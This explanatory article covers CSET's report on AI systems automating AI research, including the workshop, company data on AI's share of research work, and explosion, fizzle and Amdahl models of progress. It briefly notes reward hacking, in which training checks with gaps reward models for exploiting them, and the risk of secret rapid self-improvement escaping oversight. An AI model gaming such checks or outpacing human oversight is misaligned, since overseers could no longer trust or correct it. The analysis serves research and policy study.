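# When AI Builds AI: the CSET report on automating AI research

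## The report, the workshop behind it and its main terms

AI companies use their own AI systems to help build the next ones. The systems write code, run experiments and grade one another's answers, and each new generation takes over some work that people used to do. *When AI Builds AI*, by Helen Toner, Kendrea Beers and colleagues, is a report on whether this practice will remain a convenience for programmers or could speed up AI progress so much that people lose control of it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, published the report on 27 January 2026. It grew out of a workshop the centre held in July 2025.

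CSET opened in early 2019 as part of Georgetown's School of Foreign Service, to give policymakers analysis of new technologies and their effects on national and international security. Its main funder, the foundation Open Philanthropy, increased its grant a few years later, bringing the centre's total funding for 2019 to 2025 to more than $100 million. Toner, who was CSET's interim executive director when the report came out, had previously worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, according to Georgetown University's profile *Helen Toner*.

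### A day and a half behind closed doors

In *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, a talk published at the end of May 2025, Toner listed "how much can AI improve AI?" among three technical disagreements central to AI policy. Two months later CSET held a private workshop, lasting a day and a half, with people from frontier AI companies (those that develop the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), government, academia and civil society. They discussed how AI can contribute to AI research, what would follow if that contribution grew slowly or quickly, which measurements would distinguish these cases, and what governments might do.

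Toner and colleagues wrote *When AI Builds AI* partly to bring the discussion of automated AI research to a wider audience. The subject is commonplace inside AI companies. OpenAI, for example, has announced that it wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Elsewhere, Toner and colleagues write, the prospect is almost unheard of. Some weeks after the report was published, Shakeel Hashim described the same gap in the newsletter Transformer. In *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, he wrote that the idea draws chuckles and jokes in Washington and Westminster, while in San Francisco "the mood turns somber".

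Fourteen people signed the report. Six of them organised the workshop or led the drafting: Toner, Beers, Colin Shea-Blymyer and Evelyn Yee, all then at CSET; Steve Newman of the Golden Gate Institute for AI; and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The other eight include Kathleen Fisher, who once ran an office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and Stephanie Ballard of Microsoft.

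The workshop participants held widely differing views. Thomas Larsen co-wrote "AI 2027", an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and progress then accelerates sharply. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control, also considers a rapid speed-up a real possibility. Sayash Kapoor, the best-known sceptic at the workshop, wrote "AI as Normal Technology" with Arvind Narayanan. It compares AI to electricity and the internet and predicts that its effects will arrive gradually. Kapoor did not help write the report and is named only in the acknowledgements, with five other participants, although Toner and colleagues adapted two of their diagrams of possible futures from one of his posts.

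### What the work consists of, and what counts as automating it

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters, which training sets. During training, the model repeatedly predicts text or attempts tasks, and after each round a computer shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have given a better result. Training uses a lot of compute, the computing power of specialised chips. Companies also need compute to run finished models and to try out ideas for new ones.

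In this work, an experiment usually tests such an idea. Suppose a researcher suspects that removing duplicate pages from the training text would help. The researcher trains two small models, one on the text with duplicates and one on the text without. The researcher may then compare how well each model predicts text it has not seen, or how well it scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a November 2025 essay in Asterisk that Larsen, Kapoor and others wrote after the workshop, describes benchmarks in a note as "exams, but for AI systems." If the model trained on the cleaned text does better, the team tries the change at a larger scale and may eventually use it to train the company's next big model.

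Toner and colleagues define AI R&D as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. This includes gathering data, developing new algorithms and training methods, building tools for models to use, and designing and manufacturing better chips for AI. They exclude the use of AI in other sciences, such as drug discovery, except as something that faster AI progress might affect.

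Toner and colleagues use "AI R&D automation" to mean any use of AI that accelerates AI R&D. The term is deliberately broad. It covers a chatbot that finds a bug in ten minutes instead of an hour, and it would also cover a laboratory with no people in it. Full automation is the stage at which AI systems drive the entire process. Short of that stage, the report does not distinguish between AI that helps a researcher and AI that replaces one in part of the job, because real workflows mix the two.

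This definition of automation seems to describe practice accurately, but it can mislead. It makes "Companies are automating AI R&D" true as soon as one engineer saves an hour, and a reader who has full automation in mind will take the sentence to mean far more. The definition also requires a gain in speed. If staff use a tool all day and get no faster, they have not automated anything by this test, so measuring automation means measuring how much time AI saves, which is hard to do.

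Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, avoids this difficulty in its *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026. The primer defines AI R&D automation as the growing delegation of research work to AI, whether or not this saves time.

Recursive self-improvement, a related term that causes more confusion, is a process in which AI systems develop more capable successors, which do the same in turn. AISI uses the term only when no human intervention is needed. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, told TIME that "in the broadest sense" it is already happening, a remark that Transformer repeated. Hubinger was speaking of systems that contribute to their successors while people still direct the work, so his statement does not conflict with AISI's narrower definition.

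### Good's explosion and the case of the spreadsheet

The idea that such a process might run away dates to 1964, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about the first machine more intelligent than any person. Because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that beat people at all intellectual work "could design even better machines", as quoted in Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026). Those machines could then design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", after which "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

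Toner and colleagues quote Good's conclusion but leave out the step his argument depends on, in which machines design better machines. That step leads to an explosion only if the improvements do not shrink from one generation to the next. Good took this for granted and thought the explosion unquestionable. He also started with a machine that had already surpassed people. The workshop participants started with much less capable systems, which do some of a researcher's tasks well and others badly, and asked whether piecemeal help from them could grow into the same loop.

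In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered the methods behind today's AI, joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion. They urged governments to act, as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*.

The rival view is that AI is one more software tool. People who hold it compare AI assistants to modern programming languages, which spared programmers from writing machine code, or to electronic spreadsheets, which replaced paper ones. The comparison with programming languages is stronger than it may look, because better languages made it easier to write better languages, yet this loop of self-improvement did not lead to runaway progress in software. Programmers moved on to the parts of the job that the tools could not do. Much of the dispute is about whether AI will leave any such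 parts for people.

### The five findings

Toner and colleagues condense the workshop into five takeaways:

1. Highly automated AI research could catch governments badly off guard. Experts disagree about how likely it is that progress will accelerate dramatically and produce extremely dangerous systems, but it is possible, and reason enough to prepare now.
2. Frontier AI companies already use AI to speed up their research, and they use it more as the models improve. They often put a new model to work on research before they release it to the public.
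3. Experts do not agree on whether AI progress will accelerate or level off. They start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not bring them together, and an intelligence explosion may be hard either to see coming or to rule out.
4. Better measurements would be worth having all the same. The benchmarks and other evidence that exist are not enough to gauge how far automation has come or to forecast where it is going.
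5. Outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to disclose. Carefully designed transparency rules could improve on that, and the first laws on frontier AI do little about this particular subject.

### How much weight the report can bear

The report records the views of some well-placed people, but its documentation is thin. Toner and colleagues name 20 participants, counting authors and acknowledgements, but give no full list or total. They also published no poll. They found "broad consensus" that scenarios like an intelligence explosion are possible and call for preparation, but "possible" can mean a chance of one in a hundred or one in two, and a government would prepare differently for each. Forecasters attended, so the workshop should have been able to produce at least rough probabilities. The consensus is also among people who accepted an invitation to spend a day and a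 half on the subject.

Much of the new evidence is anonymous. For example, a successful machine learning researcher told the workshop that on well-chosen tasks AI models did in 30 minutes what would otherwise have taken hours. Toner and colleagues do not name the researcher, describe the tasks or say how much of a working week such tasks fill. No author lists Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind as an employer, so a reader cannot tell which company's practice an anecdote describes.

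When AI Builds AI was published six months after the workshop, which took place before OpenAI released GPT-5. The report does cite some later work, such as a December 2025 study of how Anthropic's staff use AI and a benchmark that OpenAI published that autumn. But its impressions of what the tools could do, and the judgements based on them, date from the middle of 2025.

The workshop participants "did not settle on strong policy recommendations", and the report offers a set of options instead. It therefore can't fairly be cited as an expert endorsement of a particular law.

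Still, holding the workshop in private had a benefit. Toner and colleagues point out that companies have reasons to publish selectively, including the wish to attract investors. Staff who speak without attribution have less reason to promote their companies, and their private accounts supported the public ones: heavy use of AI inside the companies is not "merely marketing hype". This is useful evidence of how much people use the tools, but much weaker evidence of how much faster the research goes, since the people who reported a speed-up were judging their own work.

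The format also put opponents in the same room, and the most valuable result may be their joint essay. Larsen, Kapoor and Nicholas Carlini, another participant, used the workshop to look for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. Carlini then wrote a first draft for the two camps to rework, and the Asterisk essay sets out eleven points on which they agree. One is that when AI automates part of the research process, something else becomes the bottleneck, so research speeds up, but not dramatically, until AI can match top humans at virtually everything. Another is that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous and governments should watch for it.

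Larsen's side conceded that partial automation has modest effects, and Kapoor's side conceded that a hidden intelligence explosion deserves government attention, though they do not expect one. This signed agreement between opponents counts for more than consensus among allies, but it covers only the next few years and some policies. The two sides say they still disagree "wildly" about the long term.

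### Reception

Axios got the report first and covered it on the day of publication. Its article, *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026), attributed to CSET's researchers the view that the growing use of AI in research is "a sign that fully automated AI research and development is on the way". Toner and colleagues had attributed that view to "some observers" and presented it alongside the view of AI as a software tool. The article also conflated recursive self-improvement with models that keep learning after their training ends, which is a different technique.

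Toner has been blunter in person than in the report. Toner told TIME that the attempt by the world's richest companies to fully automate AI research "deserves a 'what the fuck' reaction", a remark that Transformer picked up. TIME returned to the subject on 7 August 2026 with Booth's *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (2026), to which Toner again contributed. By then Anthropic had published "When AI builds itself", a separate document with a similar title, which drew on the company's internal data to warn that recursive self-improvement may come sooner than expected, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

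## What AI already does in the making of new AI

Large AI companies mostly divide research between two jobs, and Toner and colleagues use the same division to describe AI R&D. Research scientists look for new knowledge. They come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve compute. Research engineers write the code for experiments, watch for crashes during runs, look for bugs, make programs faster and put together datasets. Many people do some of both. The companies also have to raise money, hire staff and rent or buy computers, but the report concentrates on experiments and training.

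### Six kinds of work

Little research exists on how people in these jobs spend their days. For a finer breakdown, Toner and colleagues use a small study from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports hour-long interviews with eight researchers and engineers, three of whom worked, or had recently worked, at large industry labs. Their descriptions covered six kinds of work: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running experiments, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work.

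All eight researchers described engineering and debugging as important and potentially very slow. Six said that a great deal depends on the initial plan, because a badly chosen topic harms all the work that follows, yet they seemed to spend few hours choosing one. So the time a task takes is a poor guide to its importance, and AI could take over most of a researcher's working week while still leaving people to make the decisions that determine whether a project succeeds.

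Toner and colleagues sort Owen's categories by job. They give hypotheses and experiment design to scientists, running experiments and analysis to engineers, and the last two to both. Experiment design and analysis fit this sorting poorly. Owen counts writing code and debugging as part of experiment design, which would make them scientists' work. Analysis goes to engineers, although Toner and colleagues' own list has scientists interpreting unexpected results. This matters for forecasting because most people expect AI to take over engineers' work first, but Owen's interviewees thought analysis would be among the hardest parts to automate, since it takes deep reasoning about new situations and has to be reliable.

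### One idea, step by step

Suppose the researcher who removed duplicate pages from the training text thinks that removing near-copies might help too. Many pages are near-copies, such as a news story that fifty sites have reprinted with small changes.

The researcher first looks at what others have tried. A language model can find and summarise the relevant papers in minutes, but somebody has to decide which of their results to believe. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, lists that decision among the things people still do better than its model Claude, along with choosing problems and recognising a dead end.

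A person probably still comes up with the hypothesis. One Anthropic employee said that "humans have ideas", which the models then implement and test. But in April 2026 Anthropic described a project in which people picked an open problem in AI safety and wrote the scoring rules, and Claude agents worked on it and designed every experiment themselves.

The next step is writing the code, where the work has changed most. The researcher describes the experiment to a coding agent, a system in which a language model reads and edits files, runs the result and tries again when something fails. The agent writes a program that compares pages and drops the near-copies, then adapts the training script. According to Anthropic, Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. Claude also debugs. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training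 jobs, an engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the machines. Claude traced the fault to one obscure debugging setting in about two hours, a job that would normally have taken two to three days.

The researcher still has to check that the program does what they meant. One of Owen's interviewees doubted that handing this step to AI would help research much. The interviewee argued that someone who writes the code for a new idea sees every decision it involves, and needs to remember those decisions when something later goes wrong.

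Then the team trains two small models, one with the near-copies and one without. One interviewee described tracking such jobs by hand in a spreadsheet and consulting the documentation to submit them. AI now does more of this. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's researchers used agents notably more for monitoring runs and for technical help in August 2026 than in January. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments, but attendance has fallen and one team has stopped holding them. People still set the research priorities, which determine how much compute an idea like this one gets.

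Suppose the model trained on the cleaned text does better. An agent can compare the scores and draw the graphs. But perhaps most of the near-copies removed were news stories, and the new model does better only because it was trained on less news. Someone has to think of this explanation and decide whether it is worth testing with another experiment. If the result holds up, an agent can draft the write-up, and people decide whether to use the method in the next big training run.

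Real projects do not move through these steps in strict order. Owen found that a bug or an odd result starts a small cycle of guessing and testing inside the large one. Agents seem to be taking over the small cycles first, such as working out why a job crashed or why a program is slow. These cycles have a clear end point, so it is easy to tell whether the agent has succeeded.

### Coding agents, graders and practice tasks

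At the time of the July 2025 workshop, AI helped most with coding, and Toner and colleagues give modest examples. New data scientists at Anthropic gave a coding agent the company's entire codebase and had it explain how the parts fitted together. Security engineers used it on faults that normally took 10 to 15 minutes of reading to find, and solved them three times as fast. These uses save time, but they do not obviously differ from what good software does in other industries.

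The other two uses in the report differ because the AI's output goes into the next model. In one, called "LLM-as-a-judge", a large language model (LLM) grades answers. A researcher describes a good answer, and a program sends the description to the model with an answer to grade. The model returns a score, or picks the better of two answers, and the program repeats this as often as necessary. Companies do this on a massive scale for filtering training text, grading solutions to problems and safety training. In the near-copies example, a judge could rate billions of pages for quality, which no team of people could do.

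A judge's faults can spread in the same way. If it tends to give long answers higher scores, training on those scores will push the new model towards long answers, and people may not notice because they read only a small sample.

The other use is in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by attempting tasks. This requires environments, each consisting of a task, a place to work on it and an automatic check of the result. An environment might contain a copy of some software with a bug, tools to edit and run it, and hidden tests that pass only when the bug is gone. The model tries many times, the tests identify the successful attempts, and training reinforces what the model did in those.

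Training a model takes a great many environments, and someone has to build each one. At the workshop, an employee of a frontier AI company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand, far more than one person could have made alone. This is a small version of the loop that Good imagined, with one generation of AI creating training exercises for the next. The anecdote doesn't show how good the environments were, though. If a check has a gap, it rewards the model for finding it, so a thousand environments with careless checks could be worse for training than ten good ones.

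Toner and colleagues give two reasons why AI companies get more out of AI than other companies, such as accounting firms. Their researchers know the models well, so they can choose and phrase tasks to suit the models' strengths and avoid their weaknesses. And the teams that build the models know AI research better than any other work, so they naturally develop and test models in ways that make the models good at it.

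Cost is probably a third difference between AI companies and other employers. By mid-August 2026, when OpenAI's researchers were ranked by agent use, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices the company charges customers, and the heaviest tenth were using more than $7,000 each. Few other employers would pay that much for each employee. Studies of ordinary companies may therefore understate what AI does for AI research, and AI companies' figures are a poor guide to the rest of the economy.

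### How much work has moved since

In 2025 Anthropic asked its staff how they used Claude. They reported using it in 60% of their work, but most said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. They supervised Claude on the other tasks they gave it and checked what it produced.

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its working software. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The company's leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is also conservative because Anthropic's count misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines not credited to Claude include some that other software generated automatically.

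In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that this measures the quantity of code rather than its quality and is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

Code is only part of research, and Anthropic later tried to measure the whole. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26% of AI R&D. Anthropic grades tasks on a six-step scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human intervention. Claude leads a task at AL4, when it can do most of it "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people supervise, as quoted in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

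The Chinese technology site IT之家 explained the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents of July 2026 and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude then investigated how the work was done, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades. No part of the work reached AL5, but Claude at least collaborated in more than 90% of it. Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February.

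A rise from under 1% to 26% in about half a year is very fast, even allowing for a good deal of error. But the error could be considerable, since Claude graded its own contribution. The line between collaborating and leading is also a matter of interpretation. For example, it is unclear whether an agent led a task if an engineer corrected it twice in an afternoon.

OpenAI measures its progress against goals it set in the autumn of 2025. The first was to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026, which the company defines as a system that can do clearly specified research under human direction, even tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached this goal, by its own measurements. The second is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI now describes this as a system that works under human supervision,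 so the company could reach its goal without fully automating research.

According to the same post, over the previous six months people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That is a lot of help for an intern whose definition includes tasks of several days, although the definition allows for human direction. The amount of agent work is still growing quickly. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, whereas before June their total had been below the humans'. The ratio is a better measure of activity than of achievement, because an agent that watches a training run for eight hours presumably counts as a full workday.

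OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using a list of research tasks from Epoch AI. Ho's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* proposed the list, which resembles the O*NET system for classifying occupations. In January most of the output went into research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total. This fits the company's statement that people still choose the direction, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because planning takes few words. Owen's interviewees also spent little time on planning, which does not mean they left it to others.

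In 2024, Owen's interviewees all predicted that AI would take over coding and debugging before hypotheses and analysis, and so far that order has held. They were much less accurate about speed. The two most optimistic thought that within five years agents would write and carry out experiments from a plain description. If OpenAI's claim about its intern is right, this took about two years for well-defined tasks. Four others expected better assistants that would fully automate few tasks, if any.

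### A share of the work is not a speed-up

Claude's 80% share of the code does not mean that engineers work five times as fast. By the company's own figures, an engineer now merges eight lines for every one in 2024, so seven of the eight are additional. Most of today's code therefore has no counterpart in the old workload, and Claude cannot simply have taken over 80% of what engineers used to write.

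A writer on Redwood Research's blog guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce "lots of very low value code". Some of the extra work is clearly useful. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But nobody would have spent four years on it, so Anthropic gained repairs it would otherwise have gone without, rather than saving four years of work. In the 2025 survey, staff said that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done otherwise. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog therefore calls the fraction of work done by AI a nearly useless measure, since having AI changes what work a company does. The measure still seems useful for tracking how far people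 have handed over their work, but not for measuring how much AI speeds it up.

The 26% figure has a similar problem. If this part of the work had previously taken 26% of the time, and Claude now did it instantly while everything else took as long as before, a 100-day project would take 74 days, making it about 1.35 times as fast. The share alone doesn't determine the true gain, which could be larger because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller because people have to supervise and check its work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, concluded in November 2026 that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025.

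An increase in activity may also have causes other than AI. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more compute, as OpenAI acknowledges. To tell whether the agents contributed, we would need to know how many experiments the same researchers would have run with the extra compute alone.

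A single percentage also doesn't show how AI-led tasks are spread across areas of research. A figure of 26% could mean that Claude leads about a quarter of the tasks in every area, with people involved throughout, or that it leads every task in one area and very few elsewhere, so that people only observe that whole line of research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) criticises Anthropic's figures on this point and recommends that companies report each category of task separately and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task.

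The work left to people may matter more than its size suggests. Anthropic responds to the objection that choosing the problems is the part that counts by arguing that big new ideas arrive years apart. It says progress in between comes mostly from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. This is a fair description of much AI research, but faster coding has already created a new delay at Anthropic, where engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it. The company has added an automated Claude reviewer, and a retrospective test suggested that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat service.

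Other departments now face the same shortage. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, agents in interactive use were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees have responded by building tools to keep track of the agents, and hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and less on technical expertise.

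## Four models of what happens as automation increases

People at the workshop kept misunderstanding one another because they had different pictures of how automation proceeds, so Toner and colleagues set out four models. In the first, AI's contributions to research compound and explode. In the second, they compound but fizzle out. In the third, the parts of research that AI cannot do hold back everything else. In the fourth, human work keeps changing, so there is always some left for people. More than one model may apply at once, to different degrees.

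The report presents each model only as a stylised curve, without data. The mathematics comes from other work, mostly by economists, and is mainly useful for showing which quantities determine the outcome. Researchers have tried to measure several of these quantities, with mixed success.

### Gains that compound

In the explosive model, AI at first automates a small part of AI R&D and makes it perhaps 20% more productive than it would be with people alone. Better models take on longer and more complex tasks, and the productivity boost grows to 10 times, then 100, then 1,000. AI can't do some tasks at first, but faster research soon produces models that can. Human involvement in the research and understanding of it fall towards zero. The "AI 2027" scenario is an example of this model.

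A fizzle begins the same way, and automation can go just as far. But each round of research yields too little improvement to drive the next, and capabilities level off fairly early.

The difference depends on whether the supply of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, illustrates this with imaginary AI researchers that write papers. In the example, AI already does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed, so progress can come only from better software.

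At the start, one automated researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to make the software twice as efficient, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. By then the easiest ideas are gone, so the next doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. The number of researchers doubles each time but the number of papers needed triples, so progress slows.

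Suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Two researchers finish them in a month and a half, and if the work needed per doubling keeps growing at that rate, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. All the doublings together would take eight months, and the software would then in theory be infinitely good. Physical limits would stop the process before then, but nobody knows how far those limits are above the level of the first fully automated researchers.

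Economists have a general equation for this, which goes back to a 1995 model of innovation by Charles Jones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, starts from the same equation. With S for the level of software and R for research effort, it is:

dS/dt = k · R^λ · S^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which software improves, and k is a constant. λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

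When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research effort, so R rises in proportion to S. With S in place of R, the speed of improvement is proportional to S^(1+λ−β), and the percentage growth rate to S^(λ−β). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

If λ is 1 and β is 0.8, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. With a first doubling of one month, ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, take just under six months. If β is 2 instead, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and the same ten doublings take 85 years. The dividing line is β = λ, where every doubling takes equally long. Duplicated effort matters as much as the difficulty of ideas. If β stays at 0.8 but λ falls to 0.6, the explosion becomes a fizzle because each doubling takes 1.15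 times as long as the last.

This equation doesn't produce the plateau that Toner and colleagues describe. Even when β is 2, software keeps improving by the same absolute amount every month, although its percentage growth falls. A plateau requires another constraint, such as a limit on what a given stock of chips can do.

A fizzle can also start fast. Eth and Davidson work through a case in which the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 35% longer than the one before. Software still becomes about 30 times better in slightly under a year. They compare this, very roughly, with the combined yearly gain from better software, better chips and higher spending today. A government would have little more time to react to the first year of such a fizzle than to the start of an explosion.

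### Estimates of the return to research

The ratio λ/β, usually written r, is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. The process explodes if r is above 1 and fizzles if it is below 1. The two cases with λ = 1 have r values of 1.25 and 0.5.

The attraction of r is that researchers can already estimate it from past human research, by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the effort behind it grew. Epoch AI did this for progress in image recognition from 2012 to 2022, when the compute needed to train a system of a given quality halved about every nine months. It measured effort by counting the people who published papers on the subject. Its median estimate of r was 1.4, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 0.8 and 2.4.

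Eth and Davidson collected this figure and several others, from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic problem. They adjusted upwards because the figures leave out both improvements made after a model's main training and progress that lets AI do new things rather than old things more efficiently. They judged that each might double r, and their best guess for r was about 1 to 4.

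Other estimates come from Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, and from Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, who studied chess programs. Tadepalli set them side by side:

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software, adjusted upwards | none given | 1–4 |
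| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges run from below 1 to above it. The rows also overlap; for example, Eth and Davidson's range draws on the chess result, which has its own row.

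The biggest weakness is probably the numerator, the speed at which software improves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that efficiency and research inputs both triple every year, which puts r at exactly 1. But it also lists one estimate that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year in the largest training runs, and another that it grows tenfold once every stage of development is included. With the same growth in inputs, the first would make r about 0.8, which implies a fizzle, and the second about 2.1, which implies an explosion.

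Measuring research effort is hard too. A count of authors or employees gives equal weight to a famous scientist and a new graduate, and company headcounts include sales staff. Most of the estimates also measure the compute needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to run each one. Compute also grew quickly during the years in question. If some of the progress came from having more chips to experiment with, the estimates overstate the researchers' contribution, and r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing. Eth and Davidson acknowledge this problem.

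Elaborate models can hide how rough such inputs are. A commenter on Davidson and Houlden's work objected that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses from five lab employees, and worried that readers would mistake formality for evidence. The published values of r show that an explosion on existing chips is possible, but they are too uncertain to show whether it is likely.

Tadepalli's more basic objection to the equation is that it treats quantity and quality as interchangeable. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is wrong, a million copies of a mediocre AI researcher may never produce what one excellent researcher would, and progress will depend on the tasks that the copies can't do.

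### Amdahl's law

In the report's third model, AI automates some activities, such as writing code and running experiments, but not others, such as devising whole new research programmes or operating data centres. Research speeds up until it is limited by the pace of the people doing the remaining work. They stay closely involved, and progress remains manageable.

Amdahl's law comes from computer science, where it describes how little a system gains from speeding up only one of its parts. The formula is:

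speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part being improved, and s is how many times faster that part becomes.

Suppose a project takes 100 days: 80 for coding and running experiments, and 20 for deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding and experiments ten times faster, they take 8 days and the project takes 28, which is about 3.6 times as fast. If AI makes them a hundred times faster, the project takes 20.8 days, which is about 4.8 times as fast. Even if they took no time, the other 20 days would remain, so the project could be at most five times as fast.

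If AI can speed up a share p of the work, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup to a factor of 1/(1 − p). This limit rises steeply as p approaches 1, from 5 at 80% to 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. Someone who expects an explosion can therefore accept Amdahl's law and believe that p will keep rising until it reaches 1. The disagreement is over whether p will stop rising before then.

Even the ceiling may be optimistic. Eth and Davidson point out that once AI does 95% of the tasks, all the human researchers can move to the remaining 5%, which then get 20 times as much effort. The speedup reaches the ceiling of 20 only if 20 times as many people finish those tasks 20 times as fast. That might happen for labelling data, but it seems much less likely for choosing a research direction, where extra people often just add coordination work.

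In another respect the law is too strict, because it treats every project as needing a fixed amount of each kind of work, while real teams can change the mix. When experiments take almost no effort to set up, a team can try 50 variants instead of thinking for a week about which one to test.

Tadepalli gives a formula for the ceiling that allows for such swaps. It depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which the mix of two inputs shifts when their relative cost changes by 1%. If the elasticity is zero, no task can replace any other, and automating 80% of the work gives the familiar ceiling of 5. At 0.61, Tadepalli's baseline, the ceiling is about 62, but the evidence for 0.61 is thin. The figure comes from an Epoch AI model of automation, and such models base their elasticities on how capital replaces labour across whole economies, not on how AI researchers work.

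### Human work that keeps changing

In the Amdahl model, AI gets stuck on certain tasks. In the "expanding pie" model, AI may eventually learn every task that researchers do today, but people keep finding that further progress requires new kinds of work that AI can't do yet.

In the earlier example of a 100-day project, AI does the coding and experiments in 8 days. If this creates 15 days of new work, such as checking what the agents wrote and choosing among far more results, the project takes 8 + 20 + 15 = 43 days, and the speed-up is 2.3 instead of 3.6. The maximum speed-up also falls, from 5 to 2.9, because 35 days of human work would remain even if AI did its part instantly.

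Reviewing the backlog of code at Anthropic is a small example of such new work, though the company's automated reviewer may yet take it over. The expanding pie model holds only if new human tasks keep appearing at least as fast as AI learns the old ones.

Suppose AI learns half of the remaining human-only work each year. If no new tasks appear, the 20 human days shrink to 10, then 5, then 2.5, and the ceiling rises from 5 to 40 in three years. But if 10 days of new human-only work also appear each year, the total stays at 20 days and the ceiling stays at 5. If AI learns somewhat faster, or somewhat fewer new tasks appear, the ceiling begins to climb. The expanding pie model and the explosive model thus differ in how fast AI learns human-only work relative to how fast new human-only work appears, and nobody has published good measurements of either rate.

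Progress can still be fast under a lower ceiling. The extra 15 days may go toward a better result rather than more paperwork for the same one. Toner and colleagues allow for very rapid AI R&D in this model, with people still central to it. Their claim is mainly about who does the research and only secondarily about its speed.

### When experiments are scarce

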